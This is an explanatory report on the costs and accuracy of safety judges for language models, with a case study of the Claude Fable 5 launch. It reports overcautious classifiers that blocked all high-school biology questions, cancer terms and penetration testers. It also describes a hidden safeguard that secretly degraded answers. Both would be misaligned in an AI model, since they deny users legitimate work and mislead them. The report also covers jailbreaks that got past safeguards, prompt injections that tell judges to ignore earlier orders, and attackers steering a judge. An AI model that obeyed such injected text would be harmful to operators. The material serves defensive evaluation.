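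Decision curve analysis needs no outside data on costs and preferences, according to *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008). The analyst plots net benefit over a range of weights, and if one option is best across the whole range, nobody has to agree on an exact weight. But someone still has to choose the range. Doctors can usually say roughly how many unnecessary biopsies they would accept to find one cancer, whereas an operator worried about a rare disaster may be unsure of the right weight by a factor of a million.

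### When the loss and the base rate are guesses

Suppose an operator believes that between one in 10 billion and one in 100 million requests is a serious attempt at a catastrophe, and that an attempt that gets through costs between $1 million and $10 billion on average. With the earlier values for the other layers and the judge, the judge's benefit is between $0.000005 and $5 per request. The judge costs $0.0015 per request, which is 300 times the lowest benefit and less than 1/3,000 of the highest.

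A single expected value would hide this. If the operator gave the two ends equal weight, the expected benefit would be about $2.50. That figure would look precise, but it would depend almost entirely on the high guess.

The operator can instead calculate how large the expected loss must be for the judge to break even. Since the judge stops 5% of all attempts (half of the 10% that the other layers miss), it breaks even when *b* × *L* is $0.03 per request. For a service with a billion requests a year, that is an expected loss of $30 million a year if no layer stopped any attempts. If each successful attempt cost $10 billion, the judge would break even at one attempt every 330 years. Experts who disagree about the true frequency may well agree on whether it is above or below that figure.

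The loss also has to be the extra loss that the model makes possible. Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which runs from 0 to 4, applies this idea. Its first criterion is how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. If it adds nothing, the jailbreak gets a 0 and the scoring stops. In one of Anthropic's examples, an attacker tricks a model into finding Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, assuming, as Anthropic does, that no other tool could find the flaw then. Every scanner detects it today, so the same behaviour now gets a 0.

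Each band on the scale is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. This spacing suits losses that people can estimate only to the nearest factor of ten, and it lets a company decide its response to each band in advance. Assessors can raise the calculated grade if it seems too low but can't lower it, so errors should tend towards caution.

Capability thresholds work similarly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concludes, with some uncertainty, that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic kept the previous version's biological safeguards based on this assessment, without estimating the cost of an attack.

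These approaches are reasonable for losses that an operator couldn't absorb or that would fall on outsiders, since an average over many years means little if one bad year is irreversible. But they don't limit the burden on users. With a high enough loss, any judge passes the break-even test, and under a threshold that blocks a whole subject, any judge passes without a calculation. An operator therefore also needs a limit on false alarms, like the one that Sharma and colleagues set before choosing their thresholds.

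Ranges are better for ordinary losses such as fraud or deleted files. The operator calculates the result at the pessimistic and optimistic ends of each input's range. If the judge saves more than it costs at both ends, the operator doesn't need better estimates. If the answer changes, the operator can see which input is responsible, and a month of measurement may narrow that input's range.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

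Anthropic faced this problem in June 2026, when it wanted to sell a model it considered too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. It released the model as Claude Fable 5 for general use and as Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of approved organisations. Anthropic put classifiers on Fable 5 to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Flagged requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice.

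The classifiers seemed hard to defeat. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request and didn't find one, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic acknowledged setting the classifiers more strictly than it would have liked, and said they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

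As The Hacker News (2026) points out, that figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false alarm. It is also an average over all users, so a rate of 5% could mean that everyone loses one session in twenty or that one user in twenty loses every session.

The evidence suggests something much closer to the second. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch to Opus. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that standard cancer terminology did the same, according to IlSoftware.it. An unsigned test, seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, sent the model 120 multiple-choice questions from a public exam collection, 15 in each of eight subjects. Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

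| Subject | Questions that Fable 5 blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The overall rate of 36% means little, because the tester chose the subjects and half of them are close to biology or chemistry. The rates within subjects are more informative, even with so few questions. The classifier blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, which would have been very unlikely if the true rate for that subject were below 78%. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. School biology was blocked more often than virology, so the classifier was evidently responding to the subject and very little to the danger. This fits Anthropic's decision to block nearly all biology at launch.

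Professional testers found the same concentration. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 switch to Opus on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions, and on about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for agents. Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, first letting Opus answer the flagged questions and then counting them as failures. The second method lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%. A customer who looked only at the overall score would have missed how badly the classifiers affected scientists.

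The blogger thezvi defended the launch in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* on the grounds that Anthropic would not have released the model without safeguards, so users who disliked being sent to Opus 5% of the time would otherwise have used Opus 100% of the time. On this view, let *v* be the extra value of a session with Fable over one with Opus, and *s* the share of sessions that the classifiers divert. The judge is worth running when (1 − *s*)*v* exceeds the cost of judging plus the expected loss from threats that still get through. At 5%, users keep about 95% of the extra value if the diverted sessions are no more valuable than the rest. A biologist whose sessions are mostly diverted gains almost nothing but is no worse off than the month before.

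The argument is good for the average chat user but weaker for developers who used the model through Anthropic's programming interface, where a flag produced an outright refusal unless the developer had enabled the switch to Opus. According to the unsigned test's write-up, one such error can stop a whole session in which several agents work together, so the user may end up worse off than if they had used Opus from the start. The argument also doesn't settle whether a narrower classifier would have been better. Anthropic says that waiting for one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It released a narrower biology classifier in August, about two months after the launch, so the false alarms in between were partly a result of launching before it was ready.

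At launch, one safeguard reduced the quality of answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing advanced AI models, without telling users. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised within days and replaced it with a visible switch to Opus. In a statement that Willison reproduced, the company explained that visible safeguards have to be robust because users can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and have very few false positives. In terms of the formula, Anthropic had reduced *f* but overlooked *A*. A user who doesn't know about a false alarm can't rephrase the request or try another model, and may rely on a bad answer. Users who were never affected also had reason to doubt their answers.

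Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models, and Anthropic suspended them for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit one. Fortune reported that the government feared hostile actors could do the same. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the model returned the next day.

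Anthropic also reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, blocking the technique prevented very little extra harm, and by the break-even formula the classifier was hard to justify on security grounds alone. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, but it also had a strong commercial reason to add the classifier if that helped end the suspension. For a company in that position, the loss from a jailbreak includes the effects of any action a regulator may take in response.

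The disruption to programmers may have been considerable. The blog rentierdigital reports a test by a project called BridgeMind, in which 9 of 12 debugging tasks went to Opus after the relaunch. The testers scored those nine as zero, and the model's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. Twelve tasks from a second-hand account can't establish a rate, but the direction is consistent with Anthropic's own warning.

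Anthropic then reduced the false alarms in stages. After the 85% cut in biology-related switches in August, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. With the release of Fable 5.1 in September, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his customers wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. *A* should also include lost customers, who are easy to overlook because they no longer produce false alarms to count.

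The remaining safeguards still measurably reduce performance. On the blog of the software vendor Waxell, Logan Kelly compares the two versions of the new model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, and Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, scored 60.9%.

None of these figures is a false-positive rate. We can't tell how many false alarms remain after a fall of 85% or 60% without knowing the starting rate, and Anthropic's launch figure of under 5% includes both false alarms and justified blocks. Missing more threats could also reduce interventions. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* describes the 60% as a reduction in false positives, whereas Axios describes it as a reduction in interventions. The system card says only that Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch and is still more likely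 to trigger than Claude Opus 5.

The system card counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier was not supposed to block that kind of use. Anthropic's list of uses that Fable 5 should block includes penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its own systems and report the weaknesses. Anthropic accepts that this is ordinary professional work, but it can't yet verify who is authorised to do it. When the classifier blocks an honest tester, Anthropic therefore counts the block as correct. A break-even calculation should count the tester's lost work against the classifier.

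## Detection, speed and price of the main kinds of judge

In one 2026 comparison, judges caught between 18% and 95% of plainly harmful requests, and their ranking changed with the threat. A team that tries one weak judge may therefore wrongly conclude that judging is useless for its system.

Most candidate judges for text are guard models, prompted general models or encoder classifiers. An encoder reads the text in one pass and outputs a score, whereas guard models and prompted general models usually generate a verdict as text. Encoders can be a hundredth of the size of a typical guard model, which makes them fast and cheap to run.

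### An early result in favour of general models

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared six general models with five specialised products. They used a short prompt to ask each general model whether a request was harmful. Their benchmark, BELLS, had 990 plain requests and more than 5,000 that used jailbreaks to disguise similar content. All six general models beat all five products on a combined score. The best, GPT-4, caught about 87% of harmful requests, whether plain or disguised, and flagged 1.5% of harmless ones.

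Some products caught almost no plain requests. Lakera Guard caught 66.5% of them, Prompt Guard 4.9% and LLM Guard 0.2%. (The headings for plain and disguised requests appear to have changed places in the study's summary table, because the figures under "adversarial" match the averages of a separate table on plain requests.)

These scores are weak evidence against specialised judges in general. Prompt Guard and LLM Guard look for jailbreaks and prompt injections, not for harmful subjects. The best of the five products, NVIDIA's NeMo, ran GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt, so it was also a prompted general model. The researchers tested one guard model, Llama Guard 4, on the plain requests. It averaged about 63% over 11 kinds of harm, compared with 75% for the weakest general model.

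Mariaccia and colleagues also found that general models often answered requests that they classified as harmful when asked to judge them separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this with up to 30% of such requests and Mistral Large with more than half. A second call to the same model can therefore catch some harmful requests it fails to refuse, and a team can try this before looking for a separate judge.

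### Plainly harmful requests and answers

The follow-up, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), covered far more guard models. It tested 33 systems from 17 developers and measured detection, false positives, delay and cost together. None of the three researchers sells guardrails. Of the 33 systems, 24 were tested on requests, 23 on answers, and 19 on jailbreaks and prompt injections.

The first test used 100 requests for each of 11 kinds of harm and 300 harmless requests. The table shows some of the results.

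| Judge | Kind | Harmful requests caught | False positives | Time per request | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Guard model | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | $0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General model | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s | $0.06 |
| Ministral 3B | General model | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 s | $0.03 |
| Lakera Guard | Commercial classifier | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
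| GPT-5.2 | General model | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 s | $0.49 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Guard model | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 s | $0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General model | 64.6% | 0.0% | 0.68 s | $0.11 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Guard model | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 s | $0.02 |

The best guard model and the best general models had about the same detection rate, and the differences between the top three were not statistically significant. Detection rates varied much more among guard models, and among general models. A team that tried only ShieldGemma, whose own policy covers just four types of harm, would have thought very poorly of guard models.

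Settings explain part of the spread. Qwen3Guard can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and its catch rate falls from 94.9% to 82.3% if "controversial" doesn't count as a flag. Counting it added no false alarms here because the researchers left out borderline requests, but it would probably add some on real traffic. For general models, the wording of the prompt matters. A longer prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%. Waibl and colleagues gave every general model the short prompt, so a team could get noticeably higher accuracy from Sonnet than their results suggest.

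The false-positive rates are too imprecise for a break-even calculation. A judge that raises no false alarms on 300 harmless requests could still have a true rate of up to 1.3%. The judge in the earlier example flagged 0.05% of harmless requests and broke even if a threat cost $3,000. At 1.3%, it would break even only if a threat cost $53,000. The test is precise enough to show that Lakera Guard's 20.3% rate is a concern, but not that Qwen3Guard's rate is low enough for a busy service.

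The averages also hide weaknesses against particular threats. GPT-5.2 caught 99.8% of requests about hacking and malware but only 66.6% of those about self-harm. Ministral 3B caught 96.2% of the self-harm requests, and Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 38.2%. Each of these figures is based on 100 requests and could be off by about nine percentage points, far less than the gap between Ministral and Haiku. For the operator of a mental-health app, the self-harm results would be more useful than the overall ranking.

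The same judge can also do better on answers than on requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 74.0% of harmful requests and 91.3% of harmful answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 92.1% of harmful answers. Ministral 3B caught the most, 96.1%, but also flagged 6.9% of harmless answers. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 95.8% and flagged none of the harmless ones. The harmful answers came from an uncensored model told to be as harmful as possible, so they were probably easier to recognise than a subtle lapse by a commercial model.

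The ranking was nearly distorted because an uncensored Mistral model wrote some of the harmful test requests, and one of the judges, Ministral 3B, comes from the same family. In the first run, Ministral caught about 97% of harmful requests and beat the other judges by a wide margin. After the researchers had another model paraphrase the Mistral-written requests, Ministral's score fell to 94%, while no other judge's score changed much. A team that generates its own test threats should avoid using a model related to any judge it wants to compare.

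### What the price covers

The costs for Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma in the table assume that a rented GPU handles one request at a time. When Waibl and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard-8B in large batches on a cheaper GPU, its cost fell from 13 cents to less than half a cent per 1,000 requests. But a request in a batch has to wait for the others, so an operator can't count on getting the lowest price and the shortest delay together.

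A service with little traffic also pays for the time its GPU is idle. The researchers paid $1.50 an hour for the cheaper GPU, which comes to about $1,100 a month however few requests arrive. The provider of gpt-oss-120b charges by use, so that model would be cheaper below about 17 million requests a month.

False alarms can easily cost more than running the judge. At $2 each, a false-positive rate of 0.3% costs about $6 per 1,000 requests, nearly 100 times the price of running gpt-oss-120b. Unless false alarms cost almost nothing, an operator has little reason to choose between these judges on price before measuring how often each flags its own harmless traffic.

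The median specialised judge was about five times faster than the median general model, partly because many specialised judges ran locally, with no network delay. When the researchers called judges over the internet, most specialised ones answered in 0.21 to 0.34 seconds, while the median general model took 0.9 to 1.0 seconds. Whether users notice the delay depends on what the judge checks. Artificial Analysis points out that a check on the request can often run alongside the main model, whereas a check on the answer may have to hold text back.

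### Harmful requests in disguise

The results for jailbreaks look quite different. Waibl and colleagues tested five dedicated detectors and 14 general models on about 17,000 disguised harmful requests and 1,945 harmless requests, most of which used the same kinds of disguise. They counted flagging a harmless request as a false positive, however suspicious its form. The median false-positive rate was 50.4% for the dedicated detectors and 14.2% for the general models.

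| Judge | Kind | Disguised harmful requests caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Dedicated detector | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General model | 88.2% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | General model | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General model | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| PIGuard | Dedicated detector | 72.7% | 58.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | General model | 68.2% | 6.1% |

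The dedicated detectors seem to react more to the disguise than to the request inside it. That is acceptable for operators whose ordinary customers never write this way, because flagging every disguise then causes few false alarms. The 50.4% therefore does not predict results on ordinary traffic. PIGuard, for example, flagged 58.5% of the harmless requests here but only 0.3% of the harmless texts in the prompt injection tests. The averages also depend heavily on one sentence, because all the harmless prompts in one of the three underlying datasets were built around it.

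Newer or larger general models mostly raised fewer false alarms but did not catch more threats. In five of six pairs of models from the same developer, the newer or larger one had the lower false-positive rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of harmless requests, compared with 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, and caught about as many harmful ones. But in three of those five pairs, the catch rate fell too. Ministral 14B flagged 9.7% of harmless requests, compared with 29.3% for the 3B version, but also caught fewer harmful ones (68.3% compared with 74.4%). Some of this improvement may only reflect a higher threshold for flagging anything. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, which caught 88.2% of harmful requests, compared with 67.3% for the 20B version, but raised more false alarms.

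The Claude figures include blocks by Anthropic's safety classifiers, which sometimes stopped the test prompt before the model could give a verdict. Waibl and colleagues counted each block as a flag. Without those cases, Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate would be 3.5%. An operator who uses a commercial model as a judge also gets the provider's safeguards and has to decide how to treat a blocked call.

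Some models refused to judge some of the prompts. The smaller gpt-oss model returned no usable verdict on about a quarter of the prompts in the jailbreak and injection tests, and the researchers left those cases out of its score. A live system still has to handle those prompts. If it lets them through, some threats pass unchecked, and if it blocks them, false alarms rise.

Seventeen of the 19 judges caught fewer than half of the harmful requests that used one form of disguise, and the other two also flagged most of the harmless ones. An operator worried about that disguise would gain little by replacing one judge on this list with another.

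### Prompt injection and the case against language models

Dedicated detectors did much better than general models on prompt injection. On two public collections, PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections with 0.3% false positives. Lakera Guard caught 95.6%, which was not significantly more, and had 14.4% false positives. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 69.2%.

The comparison put the general models at a disadvantage because they were prompted to judge whether a text was harmful, not whether it was an injection. An instruction to ignore earlier orders and change the subject may be harmless, so a model that correctly answered "not harmful" was marked as missing an injection. This mainly affected one collection, where many injections involved nothing dangerous. PIGuard caught 85.2% of those, and the best general model caught 50.0%. On the other collection, PIGuard caught 99.0% and GPT-5.2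 caught 96.0%. A team should ask a general model directly about injections before rejecting it. In Fomin's tests, a change of wording alone greatly changed one model's catch rate for planted instructions.

Lakera, the company behind LakeraGuard, argues that nobody should rely on a language model to detect prompt injection. A language model tends to follow instructions in whatever it reads, so an attacker can write instructions for the judge as well as the main model. If the judge follows them, the log shows an ordinary "safe" verdict. Lakera says its own classifier can't be steered this way because it doesn't follow instructions. It also says a classifier is faster and cheaper, and always gives the same verdict on the same text. The company still recommends language models for interpreting an operator's own policies, once a classifier has screened the text.

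Lakera has a commercial interest in this conclusion and gives no measurements. The BELLS-O results support its claims about speed, and the two best injection detectors were both dedicated ones. The results can't settle Lakera's central claim, because the researchers used fixed prompts and didn't try to manipulate a particular judge. In the same tests, Lakera's product flagged 20.3% of plainly harmless requests, a drawback the company doesn't mention, while several language models flagged fewer than 1%.

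A classifier is protected from one kind of attack because it doesn't follow instructions, but an attacker can still look for wording that it scores as safe. The lightweight classifiers that Majhi and colleagues tested also didn't follow instructions, and they passed most attacks from unfamiliar sources with high confidence. General models are consistent too, and varied very little between repeated runs on plain requests. But a classifier's results can change when it is updated. Lakera Guard's false-positive rate on plain requests rose from 16.0% to 20.3% in about six months, probably because the company had changed the product.

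The argument is strongest where the judge reads material from outsiders, such as web pages and emails. There, an operator has good reason to use a dedicated detector or to withhold untrusted text from a language-model judge. The argument is much weaker against using language models to spot openly harmful requests, because people often send these without trying to influence the judge.

### Small encoder classifiers

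PIGuard and Meta's two Prompt Guard 2 models are encoders. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model (86 million parameters) took about 0.03 seconds per prompt in tests by Waibl and colleagues. PIGuard was as fast on most of the data but took 1.1 seconds per prompt on a collection of very long ones. A team should therefore time an encoder on texts of the length it expects.

The larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 93.1% of jailbreak prompts that other researchers had collected from public sources, but less than 3% of harmful requests placed among harmless questions and answers. It caught 93.5% of injections in one collection and 22.8% in the other. Such uneven results are to be expected from a judge that has learned certain familiar forms of attack.

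The judges had different training data and different jobs, so these results don't show that encoders are worse than models that write out a verdict. A fair comparison would train both designs on the same examples. The 395-million-parameter classifier in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* matched much larger reasoning models, so a small judge isn't necessarily weak. Similarly, the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard caught 92.7% of plainly harmful requests, about two percentage points fewer than the 8-billion-parameter version, and cost less than a fifth as much to run in batches.

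An encoder is therefore worth trying first for a narrow threat with plenty of examples, but it is riskier as the only judge for a product where harm can take many forms.

### Why another benchmark favoured guard models

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found that general models raised more false alarms than guard models. The benchmark takes about 200 items, half of them harmful, from each of seven public safety collections, and every judge is tested on the same items. The table leaves out one collection, on everyday moral judgements, because guard models don't cover that subject.

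| Judge | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Six general models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard (7 billion) | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis (7 billion) | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 3.8% | 50.2% |

This doesn't directly contradict the 50.4% and 14.2% from BELLS-O, because the specialised systems behind the 50.4% were jailbreak and injection detectors, whereas Hu tested models that classify harmful content. Waibl and colleagues tested such models only on plain requests and answers, where most judges of both kinds rarely flagged anything harmless.

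The general models were different too. Hu's six were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items, but the other five still averaged about 22% across all seven collections. Two commercial models that Hu ran for reference flagged far fewer harmless items, 5.7% for GPT-4.1-mini and 9.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, which is within the range of the guard models. They missed 24.9% and 19.4% of harmful items, respectively.

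Hu's harmless items were also harder. One collection consists of safe questions that sound dangerous, and another includes harmless statements about minority groups. BELLS-O removed borderline cases from its plain requests. The guard models WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage on some items because their training data overlapped with the collections that share their names.

Much of Llama-3.1-8B's apparent caution was a response to the format of the question. Hu asked general models to choose between (A) for flag and (B) for don't flag. When Hu swapped the letters, Llama-3.1-8B's false alarms on the dangerous-sounding questions fell from 97% to 33%. Rewording the instructions but keeping the original letters lowered them to 49%. When testing a small general model as a judge, it is worth trying both orders, which takes minutes.

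Hu also checked whether the judges' confidence was accurate, which matters to an operator who wants to set a threshold based on how harmful each kind of error is. All six general models were overconfident. An operator can correct this by dividing the log-odds of each score by a constant fitted on labelled cases. For Llama-3.1-8B the constant was 9.0, which turns a confidence of 99% into one of about 62%. The correction reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, depending on the model, without changing any verdicts. Half of Hu's items were harmful, so an operator would still have to adjust the probabilities for real traffic, where harmful items are much rarer.

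### What a single score hides

Artificial Analysis compared guard models on 7,232 prompts from three public collections. NVIDIA, its partner for the comparison, made several of the models, some of which appear in more than one version. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently, and it published the prompts, so others can check whether the prompts favour any supplier.

The comparison is more useful for choosing among guard models than for deciding between guard models and general ones, because the only general models it includes are the two gpt-oss models, run with a short prompt that Artificial Analysis wrote and describes as exploratory. Its timings are easier to compare than those from BELLS-O, because all but one of the judges ran on the same class of hardware with no internet delay.

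The headline measure is the average F1 score, which combines the catch rate with precision and so depends on how common threats are in the test. Suppose a judge catches 90% of threats and flags 5% of harmless prompts. Its F1 would be 0.70 on a collection of real chatbot prompts where 7% are toxic, but 0.92 on a hand-written collection where 44% are unsafe. The average includes both kinds of collection. Artificial Analysis also reports each judge's catch rate and the share of safe prompts it allows, which a team should use in its own calculations.

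### Rejecting judges that are worse on every measure

One judge dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The judges that no other judge dominates make up the Pareto frontier. A team can normally reject the rest, because each is worse than some judge on the frontier on at least one measure and better on none.

In the earlier table of plain requests, Qwen3Guard-8B dominates GPT-5.2. It caught more threats, raised no more false alarms, took less than a fifth of the time and cost about a quarter as much. It doesn't dominate gpt-oss-120b, which was cheaper when requests came one at a time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, which missed about a third of the threats but cost two cents less per 1,000 requests. ShieldGemma, which caught 18.3% of the threats, is on the frontier because it was the fastest judge in the table.

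The team also needs to set minimum requirements, because a judge can be on the frontier and still be unsuitable. If the team wants a judge that catches at least 90% of plainly harmful requests, flags at most 1% of harmless ones and answers within half a second, only Qwen3Guard-8B in that table qualifies. Without the time limit, the team could also consider gpt-oss-120b.

Small differences are weak grounds for choosing a judge. The gap of 1.4 percentage points in catch rate between Qwen3Guard-8B and gpt-oss-120b may be due to chance, and a false-positive rate of 0.3% is one request in 300. The frontier also has to be drawn separately for each threat, because GPT-5.2 is poor value for plain requests but was one of the strongest judges on disguised ones.

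A more serious problem with using published catch rates this way is that they don't show whether a judge catches threats that the existing layers miss. In the earlier invented example, judge A caught 950 of 1,000 threats and judge B caught 600. If they were equal in other respects, A would rank above B, yet only B caught anything that the existing layers had missed. A team can safely use published figures to reject judges that are too slow, too expensive or too ready to flag harmless text. Before rejecting a judge for its catch rate, the team should test it on the threats that get through the current system.

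### Conditions that the benchmarks leave out

None of these comparisons measures how much coverage a judge adds, because each one tests the judge without a main model or other safety layers. Waibl and colleagues deliberately counted every disguised harmful request as a threat, whether or not it would have worked on a real model. A well-trained main model may therefore have refused many of the requests that were caught.

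The tests also cover only a single request, or a single request and its answer. A user who reaches a harmful result over twenty turns may never send a message that looks like the ones in these collections. Most of the BELLS-O requests for harmful content are short, direct and in English, so a product that handles long contracts or source code needs its own tests.

The comparison also leaves out agents. A judge that recognises harmful questions may be poor at recognising harmful commands. In Yang's tests on commands, adding a rule layer usually helped more than adding another judge, so rules may be a better addition there than a second model.

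Of the prompts in these benchmarks, the chatbot prompts in the Artificial Analysis comparison most resemble live traffic. However, they come from a 2023 public demonstration, and 7% are toxic, a far higher share than most services see. A few thousand harmless requests from the operator's own traffic would give a better estimate of false alarms than any of these collections.

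## How cascades and probes lower the cost of judging

An operator can make judging cheaper without using a weaker judge. In a cascade, a cheap judge screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to a more expensive one. A probe avoids running a separate model by reading activations that the main model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the cascade to 2001 work on object detection, in which a layer that needed little computation rejected most image regions and left the ambiguous ones for heavier processing. Both methods also affect how long users wait, and a cascade can lengthen the wait.

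### Where the delay comes from

A judge adds its full running time to the response time when the main model has to wait for its verdict. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) timed this in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* by sending 2,000 chatbot prompts, one at a time, to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and stopping after the first token of each answer.

| Arrangement | Average time | Peak GPU memory |
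|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 26 ms | 6.5 GB |
| Main model with the simplest probe | 30 ms | 6.5 GB |
| Main model with the most elaborate probe | 40 ms | 7.0 GB |
| ToxicChat-T5 (0.8 billion parameters), then main model | 88 ms | 8.0 GB |
| WildGuard (7 billion), then main model | 100 ms | 21.1 GB |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion), then main model | 123 ms | 22.8 GB |

Llama Guard 3 therefore took about 97 ms. If the operator started both models together on separate hardware, the user would wait only for the slower one, and the total would fall from 123 ms to about 97 ms. A larger main model would often take longer than the guard, so the check would then add no delay. But the main model would do some work on requests that the guard then blocks.

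A chat user is unlikely to notice a 97 ms safety check. But an agent that makes 300 calls in a row, and waits for that check on each one, finishes 29 seconds later.

Checking the answer can make the user wait much longer. If the main model writes 600 tokens at 60 a second and the judge needs the complete answer, the user sees nothing for ten seconds. If the judge checks blocks of 30 tokens instead, the first text appears after half a second plus the judge's running time. Sharma and colleagues trained their answer classifier to predict, at every token, whether the full answer will turn out to be harmful. Checking at every token removes almost all the wait, but the system can't take back text the user has already seen.

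Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a probe can produce its score while the main model is writing, whereas a separate classifier is always at least one step behind.

In a cascade, some users wait much longer than the average delay. If the first stage takes 20 ms, the second takes 600 ms, and 5% of requests go to the second, the average delay is 50 ms, but those 5% take 620 ms.

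Reducing computation may not make the system faster. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes a cascade that runs its first stage on an ordinary processor and its second on a chip designed for neural networks. In offline tests, the cascade needed 14 ms of computation per request, compared with 22 ms for the second stage alone. On a live server, where the stages ran one after the other, the average was 42 ms. The live test used a different threshold and included the server's own overhead, so the results aren't directly comparable. Even so, a team should time the complete system before promising users a faster service.

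### The cost of a cascade

The average cost of judging one request is

*c₁* + *e* × *c₂*,

where *c₁* is the cost of the first stage, *c₂* the cost of the second, and *e* the share of requests that the first stage escalates. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, *e* is almost exactly the share of harmless requests that the first stage finds suspicious.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a cascade at Anthropic whose first stage cost about a third as much as its second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage's cost, *c₂*, is 1, the cascade costs 0.333 + 0.10 = 0.433, less than half the cost of running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of the cascade's cost, so halving the cost of that stage would save 38%, while halving the escalation rate would save only 12%.

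A cascade is cheaper than its second stage alone when *e* is below 1 − *c₁*/*c₂*, which is 67% here. Whether it stays below that depends on the traffic. For biology, OpenAI uses a fast first stage that only checks whether the content is related to biology. That works well for a general chatbot, but on a platform for life scientists it would escalate nearly everything, and the operator would pay for both stages.

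A judge that loses money on all traffic can be worth running on a tenth of it. A judge pays for itself when the losses it prevents exceed the cost of running it and of its false alarms. In the invented service described earlier, one threat per million requests gets past the other layers, the judge stops half of them, and its 500 false alarms cost $2 each. Suppose a threat costs $10,000 and the judge is a large reasoning model that costs one cent per request. A first stage costing $0.0002 per request escalates 10% of the traffic to the judge, including 98% of the threats the judge would have stopped.

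| Per million requests | Judge reads everything | Judge reads a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Losses prevented | $5,000 | $4,900 |
| False alarms | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Running the first stage | none | $200 |
| Running the judge | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Net result | −$6,000 | +$2,700 |

Both columns use the same judge. It prevents almost as much loss in the second column because the tenth of traffic escalated to it contains nearly all the threats it can stop. Threats are therefore almost ten times as common in that tenth as in the traffic as a whole. The table assumes that the cascade raises as many false alarms as the judge alone, although it would often raise fewer. The first stage could not replace the judge, because blocking every request it escalates would stop about 100,000 harmless ones, at a cost of $200,000.

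### How a probe reads the main model

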